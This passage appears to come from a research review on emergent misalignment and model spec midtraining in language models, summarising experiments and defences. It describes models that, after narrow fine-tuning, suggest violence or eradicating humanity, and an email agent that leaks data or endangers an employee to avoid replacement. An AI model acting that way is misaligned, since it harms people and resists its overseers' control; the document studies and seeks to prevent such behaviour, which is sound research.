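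Teachers often strengthen related traits in their students, which suggests that the connection between a teacher's trait and what its students learn is not completely random. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher that loved emerald could increase the probability of green more than that of emerald. They compared 30 traits at a time, in categories such as colours, animals and cities. The teacher's own trait gained the most in 25% of cases, compared with about 3% if the ranking were random. A closely related trait gained more than the teacher's own in 56% of cases.

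Zhao and Zhong also tested what predicts this pattern in Qwen. Transfer correlated with the effect of steering the model with the teacher's instruction (0.35 to 0.81, depending on the setting) and with how similarly two traits changed the teacher's outputs (0.28 to 0.72). Measures based on an earlier theory, that particular numbers are tied to particular traits, did much worse, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.44.

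These findings favour a combination of the steering and random-network accounts. A model could represent emerald and green with similar directions, then convert those directions into number preferences through connections that have no meaning. If the conversion is roughly linear, similar directions will produce similar numbers, even though another model could not interpret those numbers.

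## Narrow fine-tuning that causes broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model to give bad answers on one subject can make it give harmful answers on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment (EM). The training data in EM are plainly bad, unlike the harmless-looking data in subliminal learning, but they don't determine how far the bad behaviour should extend.

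### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity. Most of this broad misalignment disappeared when the users in the training data said they needed the flawed code for a security course. The code was nearly the same, so the apparent intent behind the answers also mattered.

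Researchers measure EM by having an AI judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. Fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a larger set of 48. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that Betley's group chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is probably the fairer figure.

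Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of the eight produced more misalignment than training on insecure code, and subtle errors produced slightly more than obvious ones.

### Variation between models and seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code. They counted a run as EM only if the insecure version scored significantly worse on a ten-point alignment scale. Five models met this test with at least one seed:

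| Model | Weights | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The seed clearly affected the size of the gap. But both gaps have the same sign in all five models, so the table is weak evidence that different seeds led to different kinds of solution. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found little variation between runs of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice.

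Larger models had larger gaps in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for reckless medical advice. The medical data made all 12 models significantly more misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found no clear relation between model size and misalignment. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the average effect ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Their largest model had 70 billion weights, so their result doesn't rule out Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that EM is more consistent in models above 200 billion. They also used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so they could not measure variation between runs.

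### What the misalignment rate measures

A single misalignment rate can hide which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, with 3,202 prompts, excluding any from the domain of the fine-tuning data. The overall effect correlated at 0.84 with the rate on Betley's eight questions, so this short test measures the amount of misalignment fairly well. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the short test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, yet they had become noticeably more discriminatory.

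The rate also depends on the judge and the threshold. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that one judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate at a threshold of 30 depends mostly on how often the judge gave one particular score. Small differences between published rates therefore mean little, especially when the studies used different judges.

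Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a judge may mistake the resulting errors for misalignment. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model in Domingues and colleagues' experiments, lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Part of its misalignment score may therefore come from lost ability. Lost ability can't explain the whole effect, because Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much but showed much less misalignment. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts caused almost no misalignment.

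### Narrow and broad solutions

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only on bad answers to medical questions. The model could fit these examples by giving bad answers to medical questions only, or to all questions. As in the cow example, no training example distinguishes these solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning often leads to something closer to the broad solution, but the developer can change the training to favour the narrow one.

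Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried two ways of doing this. In one, they added a penalty to the loss,

λ D(θ, θ₀),

where θ₀ is the original model, θ is the model in training, and D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much their next-token probabilities differ. They calculated it on the training examples themselves. In the other, they mixed in ordinary helpful answers on many subjects, equal to 5% of the training set, or about 270 examples. These are the shares of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-32B:

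| Training method | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions | Code data: general questions | Code data: coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.4% | 64.3% | 4.2% | 56.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.5% | 37.7% | 0% | 23.2% |
| 5% general good answers | 7.1% | 60.0% | 0% | 60.7% |

The good answers produced a mostly narrow solution with little loss of the trained behaviour. The KL penalty also prevented most of the broad misalignment, but the model learned much less of the narrow task. This is unsurprising, since the penalty discourages changes on the same examples that the model has to learn. The penalty also stopped a smaller model from learning a harmless arithmetic task in which plus and times swap meanings. Accuracy on that task was 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0% with the penalty.

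Azarbal and colleagues found that mixing about 300 good examples with harmful medical advice did not improve general alignment. Giving the good examples more weight helped, but only by reducing performance on the medical task. A KL penalty calculated on those examples gave one of the best trade-offs between the two. The variety of the examples may explain why mixing worked for Kaczér and colleagues but not for Azarbal and colleagues, who also got better results with a more diverse set of safety examples. In a later version of their work, Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by choosing examples that an aligned model predicts much better or much worse than a misaligned one.

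The same ambiguity can occur when the training data contains no bad answers. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it on mathematics problems in which users sometimes proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so "agree with the user" fitted the data as well as "agree if the user is right". After training, the model confirmed wrong answers more often, even about capital cities and medicine. This effect varied a lot across six seeds, unlike the EM results with Qwen3-8B.

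The narrow solution also seems less stable. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a narrow solution reached with a KL penalty had a higher training loss than the broad one. A little further training without the penalty made the model broadly misaligned, even though it started from the narrow solution. This suggests that the loss barrier between the two solutions is small along the path that training took, but nobody appears to have measured the barrier on the straight line between a narrow and a broad solution.

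### Features present before fine-tuning

The broad solution may be easy to reach partly because the model already represents characters who behave badly in many situations. To look for such representations, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data, so its 2.1 million features did not come from fine-tuning on bad advice. They then selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after such fine-tuning and tested what each one did.

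The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which the researchers named the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning strengthens such a persona because the persona makes the bad training answers more likely. The persona also affects answers on other subjects, which makes the misalignment broad.

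Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens useful features. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes one linked to the model's usual role as an assistant. Strengthening this feature brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. The features may therefore come from ordinary pretraining text.

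Nadaf tested more directly whether emergent misalignment needs structures the model already has. Nadaf took Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning and extracted a small set of directions that separate reckless from cautious speakers. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

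However, blocking the directions also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour. This shows that the model relied on them to learn the bad answers, but not that they determine whether the solution is narrow or broad. The directions could come from instruction training instead of pretraining, because Nadaf extracted them from a model that had been through both.

### Fine-tuning from different models

A stronger test of the starting point's effect is to change the starting point and keep the fine-tuning data the same. Wang and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Fine-tuning it on incorrect answers produced about as much misalignment as fine-tuning the ordinary GPT-4o on them.

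The result was different with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. When the researchers rewarded two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, the one without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suggest that the starting behaviour matters more here because it determines which answers the model tries.

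Comparisons between base models, which have only pretraining, and instruction-tuned models are less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein found an average gap of 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 for its base version. With Qwen3-30B, the base model showed emergent misalignment with one of two seeds, and the instruction-tuned model showed it with neither. Across all the models, those that started more aligned tended to deteriorate more, but they also had more alignment to lose.

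Askin and colleagues varied the pretraining data in a small artificial world. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They pretrained a small transformer on both kinds, trained it to give only the aligned kind, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task. For a hard task, including more misaligned answers in pretraining made the misalignment spread more widely after fine-tuning. This is direct evidence that the starting weights can affect how far misalignment spreads, although the labels had nothing to do with harm.

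A misaligned model can be the starting point for further training. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, after 40 examples of good financial advice. The model also stayed aligned when they trained it on bad advice again. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their objection applies mainly to claims about how easily it can be reversed. Repeating the GPT-4o test with answers of equal length would be worthwhile.

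### Different routes from one starting point

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the same risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some raised it again partway through, and some raised and lowered it repeatedly. If the schedules led to different solutions, one run might learn the financial advice as well as another but remain better aligned on other questions.

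The researchers looked for such a run by comparing pairs of runs where one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. With only 24 questions, the largest difference in alignment was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it fell to between 1.5 and about 4 points, so most of the earlier difference was probably noise. Across the schedules, misalignment varied mainly with training loss.

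The original model's activations, by contrast, helped predict how aligned its answers would be after the harmful fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations that each test question produced before this fine-tuning, and used a simple statistical model to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment between questions. Activations from the pretrained model, before instruction training, were also predictive.

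These results suggest that the starting weights matter more than the path training takes from them. Changing the learning-rate schedule had little measurable effect, while the model's state before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers. But the schedule runs varied only the learning rate, not the initial directions of the LoRA adapter, which can determine the solution a small linear model learns. All the runs also used one model and one dataset. They may have reached the same solution, or several solutions that were all broadly misaligned.

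The predictions are weaker evidence about the weights than they may seem, because activations also carry information about the question, and some questions give a model more opportunity to answer harmfully. Askin and colleagues found that a judge could identify such questions from their wording alone, and that fine-tuned models tended to answer them worse. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the question, researchers could fine-tune several pretrained models on the same data, vary the adapter's initial directions in each, and compare the answers to the same questions.

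### Why a local change can spread

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the inherited weights might matter. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on inputs the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. They prove that spillover is unavoidable if the weight changes that fit the training examples also affect those other inputs.

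For lazy training, let v be a step of length 1 in a direction spanned by the gradients on the training examples, and let Jₓ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the output for another input x. The overlap γ² is the smallest value, over all such steps, of the average of |Jₓv|². For a linear model with one training example and a weight change Δ, the spillover is exactly

½γ²|Δ|².

For example, a linear model might output how bad its advice is, from 0 for good to 1 for bad. A medical question has inputs (1, s), where the 1 stands for medicine and s is the strength of a feature shared by all requests for advice. A question about money has inputs (0, s). Both weights start at zero, and the model trains on one medical question with a target of 1. Gradient descent makes the smallest change that fits, so the weights end at (1, s)/(1 + s²):

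| Strength of the shared feature (s) | Length of the weight change | Output on the money question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

The weights move least in the last row, yet the advice about money changes most. Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its original weights therefore does not guarantee a narrow change. The fully narrow solution has weights of (1, 0), which requires a change of length 1 whatever s is. Adding a single good answer about money to the training data would be enough for training to reach this solution, which is a simple version of mixing in general good examples.

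In a neural network, such links depend on the gradients at the starting weights, so pretraining helps determine how strongly medical and financial questions are linked. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in their language models. The more a test question's activations had in common with those of the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning tended to shift both. This overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were in a middle layer, but only 26% in the last layer.

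The theorem covers much simpler training than the EM experiments. It assumes squared loss, few training examples and nearly constant gradients. Because it uses the smallest effect of any step, its guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, and EM datasets typically contain thousands. It also concerns only how much the outputs change. The persona features are more informative about why the changes are harmful.

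### Stopping before misalignment appears

Even if fine-tuning eventually leads to a broad solution, a model may learn the narrow task first. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every five steps during about 40 steps of training on insecure code. For each run that showed emergent misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly less aligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs, that checkpoint had at least 90% of the final ability to write insecure code. The other two had 75% and 87%, and the average over all seven was 93%.

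This resembles the cow example with a few conflicting photographs. But a non-significant difference doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe. The early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model when given adversarial prompts.

Early stopping worked less well when the training task was closer to the behaviour being tested. Models trained on reckless medical advice showed general misalignment after learning an average of 39% of the task, and none could keep 90% of its task performance while avoiding the misalignment. The financial-advice experiments of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, since misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

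Developers who can't save checkpoints could lower the learning rate instead. For GPT-4o, reducing it to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

The seed can also affect whether a model learns the task or the broader behaviour first. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base deteriorated when it had learned only 6% of the coding task, while the other learned the whole task first. Of the two Llama-3.1-70B runs, one deteriorated before it had learned any of the task and the other after it had learned 93%. Both runs of each model had the same pretrained weights and training data, so the seed can affect when the broader behaviour appears even if it has little effect on the final result.

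## Identical demonstrations that teach different values

Most of the experiments on emergent misalignment varied the fine-tuning data. Model spec midtraining keeps that data fixed and changes the weights from which fine-tuning starts. Midtraining is training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, and a model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from the same demonstrations if they had first trained on different documents. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of contrary demonstrations could undo much of the effect.

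### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Suppose a chatbot is fine-tuned on conversations containing opinions about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. A person might hold these opinions because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no wider reason. The conversations fit all three explanations, so they are ambiguous demonstrations.

Li and colleagues wrote one model spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They generated a varied set of documents about each spec and trained a separate copy of the pretrained model Llama 3.1-8B on each set. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

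The tests covered subjects that the conversations had not mentioned. To measure the first value, the researchers counted how often a model preferred the more affordable option in areas such as art, transport and fashion. For the second, they counted how often it took pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each model extended the value from its own spec to these new subjects. The results are averages over four training seeds, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain them.

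The researchers also tested whether documents about American values make a model more pro-American by themselves. They trained further copies on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations. These copies showed the values less strongly than the ones that had gone through both stages.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and measured how much the two stages reinforced each other. Let T(M, F) be how often a model expresses the value, where M is 1 if it trained on the documents and F is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. The interaction is

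[T(1, 1) − T(0, 1)] − [T(1, 0) − T(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the effect of the documents with the cheese conversations, and the second is their effect without them. If the documents raised the rate by 30 points in the first case and 20 in the second, the interaction would be 10 points. These are the measured values, in points:

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | 16.0 |
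| Gemma | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.9 | 1.0 |
| Granite | 8.4 | 6.2 |

Seven of the twelve are significantly above zero, one only marginally. Llama, the model in the original experiment, shows a clear interaction for only one of the two values. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent, though they used one seed per case and had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring.

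The starting point can affect the trained model even when the interaction is zero. In the cow example, moving the start from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0) raises the output for a cow on a beach by 0.8 both before and after training. So the interaction is zero, but the start accounts for the whole difference between the two trained models. The measure tests the stronger claim that the documents change what the model learns from the demonstrations.

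### From conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also tested whether the method could prevent harmful actions. The model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It has an opportunity to stop this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. This situation was very different from the fine-tuning data, which contained only short conversations with one question and one answer each.

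The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. Some of its arguments came from Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers applied the method to two models that had already been through instruction training. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without the documents, on answers that included written reasoning about the spec. The figures are average rates of misaligned actions:

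| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5, but most of Qwen3's improvement came from fine-tuning alone. When Baines and colleagues tested the released Qwen3 models themselves, the gap was even smaller, at 14.0% against 10.7%.

Next, Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed, at about 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples contained no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did equally well without the documents. Both versions came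 close to zero misalignment, so a harder test might still show a difference between them. The extra examples may also have left fewer solutions open, so that the starting point mattered less.

The content of the documents also mattered. The researchers compared a spec with only five rules to two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment and made the models less likely to reinterpret a safety rule as permission for a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

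### The Charter and the Coin

None of the demonstrations in those experiments contradicted the spec. To test what happens when some do, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow either of two motives. The Coin motive is to maximise profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew, since the payment for a voyage is fixed. The Charter is a set of fairness rules, none of which involves cost.

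Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if its skill meets or exceeds the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any speciality the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year. Further rules break ties, first by days since a crew's last job, then by how often it has had to wait that quarter, and finally by its rank in a register.

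In one of the fine-tuning examples, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. All five crews have the right speciality and have made fewer than three voyages that week. A crew's price is a starting fee, plus its daily rate times 15, plus any supplements:

| Crew | Skill | Total price |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

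Kest is the only crew with enough skill and is also the cheapest, so both motives lead to the same choice. If Kest's starting fee were 200 instead of 40, its price would be 565. A model following the Charter would still choose Kest, but one following the Coin motive would choose Uvara. The researchers could turn an ambiguous example into one where the motives conflict just by changing the prices.

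One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, trained on roughly 47,000 documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. A second copy trained on a similar number about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control copy trained on unrelated text. Each copy went through its documents four times, mixed with ordinary pretraining text. All three then received the same instruction training and the same 8,192 ambiguous examples, whose answers named a crew without giving a reason.

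In new cases where the motives conflicted, the Charter-trained model chose the Charter crew 90% of the time, and the Coin-trained model chose the Coin crew 92% of the time. The control chose the Charter crew 37% of the time and the Coin crew 55%. The fine-tuning examples were necessary for this result, because before training on them, the Charter-trained model chose the Charter crew only 33% of the time, and about a quarter of its answers were unreadable.

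The result held for two smaller models. The Charter documents raised Charter choices from 43% to 75% in Gemma-3-27B and from 22% to 65% in Gemma-3-12B. The smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, showed no clear effect with any amount of midtraining.

### Replacing 164 examples

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the motives conflicted and the answer followed the motive opposed to the documents. They gave the control models the same examples. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air:

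| Midtraining documents | Conflicting examples | Charter crew | Coin crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | None | 90% | 7% |
| Unrelated | None | 37% | 55% |
| Coin | None | 5% | 92% |
| Charter | 164 for Coin | 13% | 82% |
| Unrelated | 164 for Coin | 5% | 92% |
| Coin | 164 for Charter | 38% | 46% |
| Unrelated | 164 for Charter | 77% | 9% |

The Charter-trained model now mostly maximised profit. Five times as much midtraining text about the Charter raised its share of Charter choices only from 13% to 17%.

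Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions, but the Coin-trained model still chose the Coin crew slightly more often than the Charter crew. The two directions differ more when the models are compared with the control. The Charter documents had raised Charter choices by 53 points, and only 8 points of that advantage remained after the conflicting examples. The Coin documents had raised Coin choices by 37 points, and all 37 remained. The 164 examples changed the Coin-trained model's behaviour a great deal, but they changed the control's just as much.

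This resistance appeared only in GLM-4.5-Air with the larger amount of Coin midtraining. In Gemma-3-27B, the advantage of the Coin documents fell from 37 points to 6, and in Gemma-3-12B it vanished. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the GLM result needs repeating. A midtrained model's final behaviour only partly measures how much its starting point still matters, because contrary data also change the behaviour of a model without that midtraining.

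The loss may explain why so few examples can have such a large effect. Once a model has learned to answer the ambiguous examples, they produce very little gradient. The conflicting examples keep producing a large gradient as long as the model follows the other motive, so they cause most of the later changes. The same process eventually removed the effect of the starting point in the cow example when 2% of the photographs were conflicting.

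Conflicting examples can weaken the effect of the starting point even if they do not favour either motive overall. In another test with GLM-4.5-Air, 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured Coin, and most of the effect of midtraining disappeared. A linear model would behave similarly. If half of the beach photographs had the target 1 and half had −1, an output of 0 would give the lowest squared error, whatever the starting weights.

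The 164 Coin examples also made the Charter-trained model more sensitive to price. In most of the tests, the Charter crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model kept choosing the Charter crew as the researchers raised this ratio. After the conflicting examples, it chose that crew less often as the extra cost grew, so it had not simply switched from one fixed rule to the other.

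### Endorsing the Charter without following it

Questioning the models did not reveal the change. Baines and colleagues questioned two Charter-trained models, one fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples and the other with the 164 Coin examples included. The two did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the Charter. They also listed a similar number of its rules when asked how they would choose a crew, applied those rules about as often to unrelated problems, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses, and were about equally likely to say they would put a rule before profit. But the first model followed the Charter in 90% of conflicting cases, and the second in 13%.

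A developer who only asked these models about their values would not have detected the difference. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a related gap in Gemini 3 Flash, which was trained on documents about Gemini's good character. Early versions could list the intended traits but did not yet reliably show them in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the behavioural tests, but not all.

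When Baines and colleagues varied the prompt given to Gemma-3-27B, only a full description of the Charter's rules significantly increased Charter choices. A note that the model was an AI dispatcher, or that it should follow the Charter, did not.

### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

A developer cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so it matters whether midtraining can fill the gaps. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always favoured the Charter but depended on only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The other two rules concerned the weekly limit and how often a crew had been made to wait. The midtraining documents covered all seven.

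The control models learned the five demonstrated rules about as well as the Charter-trained ones, so the models didn't need the documents to learn those rules. When the choice depended on one of the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after training on the documents and 19% without that training. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The models had therefore learned something from the documents alone, but they did not apply it consistently.

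Part of the gain came from demonstrations inside the documents. About half of the documents worked through a specific case. For example, an office memo compared four crews and named the right one. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations for the two missing rules with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models.

In a separate test with ambiguous fine-tuning, they removed the worked cases for every rule from Gemma-3-12B's documents. The Charter documents then raised Charter choices from 22% to only 37%, compared with 65% when the worked cases were included. Some of the apparent effect of explaining a motive may therefore come from showing the model what to do in cases that fine-tuning leaves out.

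The researchers found a further problem when they taught models an invented programming language, "Python 4". The documents described eight unusual rules, and the fine-tuning examples used four of them. One of the other four was to write AND and OR in capitals, and another was to put underscores in large numbers. The table gives the rate at which models followed the four undemonstrated rules:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
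|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Here the models used the undemonstrated rules less after training on examples that did not require them. One possible reason is that "ordinary Python with four changes" also fits the examples, and the models had already learned ordinary Python in pretraining. The Python 4 documents were only the latest influence on the starting weights, and fine-tuning may have brought back behavior learned earlier.

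The models still solved more problems as fine-tuning continued, including ones whose reference solutions used the missing rules. They usually solved these without the rules, for example by multiplying matrices with nested loops instead of the new operator. Testing only whether the programs worked would therefore not have revealed the loss.

### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks

The dispatch experiments above trained models to copy correct answers. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model produces itself. The tasks were still ambiguous, so a model got the same reward whether it acted on the Charter motive or the Coin motive.

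They trained the base version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B on the documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the public instruction-tuned version. After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the model with weight changes from the Charter documents chose the Charter crew 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 percentage points, and both models preferred the Coin crew.

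This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning. But even with the Charter documents, this model chose the Coin crew slightly more often (32% to 26%) before any training on the task, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened that tendency. If so, the starting point influenced the result through the model's existing behaviour rather than through what the documents described.

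When the model could reason in writing, the Charter documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, and that advantage shrank slightly during 256 steps of training. The model often used the Charter in its reasoning to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases that occurred only in the documents, but then chose the Coin crew. The researchers could not tell whether the model could no longer recall some of the rules or did not apply them.

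### Why the two sets of results are compatible

In the main experiments by Li and colleagues and Baines and colleagues, the starting weights had a large influence on which solution the model adopted when no demonstration contradicted the documents. They had this influence because the cheese conversations fit both explanations and the ambiguous voyages fit both motives. The conflicting voyages made one solution fit the data better, and fine-tuning then moved most models towards it.

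How far a model moves depends on the task. Baines and colleagues also repeated the email-agent experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, replacing some of the good fine-tuning answers with answers that violated the spec. These are the rates of misaligned actions:

| Share of bad answers | Fine-tuning alone | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |
| 20% | not given | 67% |

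With 2% bad answers, misalignment rose fivefold in the model trained on the documents but was still less than half the rate of the model without them. At 20%, its rate was 67%, the same as the original model's, so the documents no longer protected it. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only at 80%.

The starting point kept more of its influence here than in most of the dispatch experiments, perhaps because the other 98% of the answers supported the spec, while in the dispatch experiments the other 98% were neutral. The bad answers were also short conversations, while the test involved an email agent, so they may have been less relevant to the test than the conflicting voyages were to new voyages.

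The original paper on model spec midtraining reported a flatter curve, which suggested that the method was robust to bad answers. Baines and colleagues point out that this curve starts at about 50% misalignment with no bad answers. That is close to the original model's rate, so the curve has little room to rise. They also point out that another result in the same paper gives 5% for the same condition. Their runs and the released model both support the lower figure.

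### Errors in real alignment data

Real alignment data probably contain some answers that contradict what the developer wants, such as flattering answers that people or AI judges sometimes approve over honest ones. The dispatch results suggest that a few hundred such answers could matter more than a large collection of documents about honesty, if they occur in cases where flattery and honesty lead to different replies. However, the researchers chose the 2% figure, and it does not estimate the error rate in real data. All 164 of their examples also erred in the same direction, whereas real errors may be less consistent.

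An error can also lie in the dataset as a whole. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but so many of the examples asked a question that the model learned to ask one all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". Checking the examples one by one would not have revealed the problem, because each was reasonable.

The dispatch results also suggest that a developer who knows which cases are decisive could fix the problem more easily by demonstrating them. In GLM-4.5-Air, 164 Charter examples raised the control model's Charter choices from 37% to 77%, without any documents about the Charter. Midtraining would be most useful for situations that nobody can demonstrate, but its effect on undemonstrated rules was partial.

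Midtraining can also prepare a model for bad examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents about a special mode, marked by a newly invented token. According to the documents, AI systems may behave badly in this mode but behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using a system prompt that put it in this mode, and tested it without that prompt.

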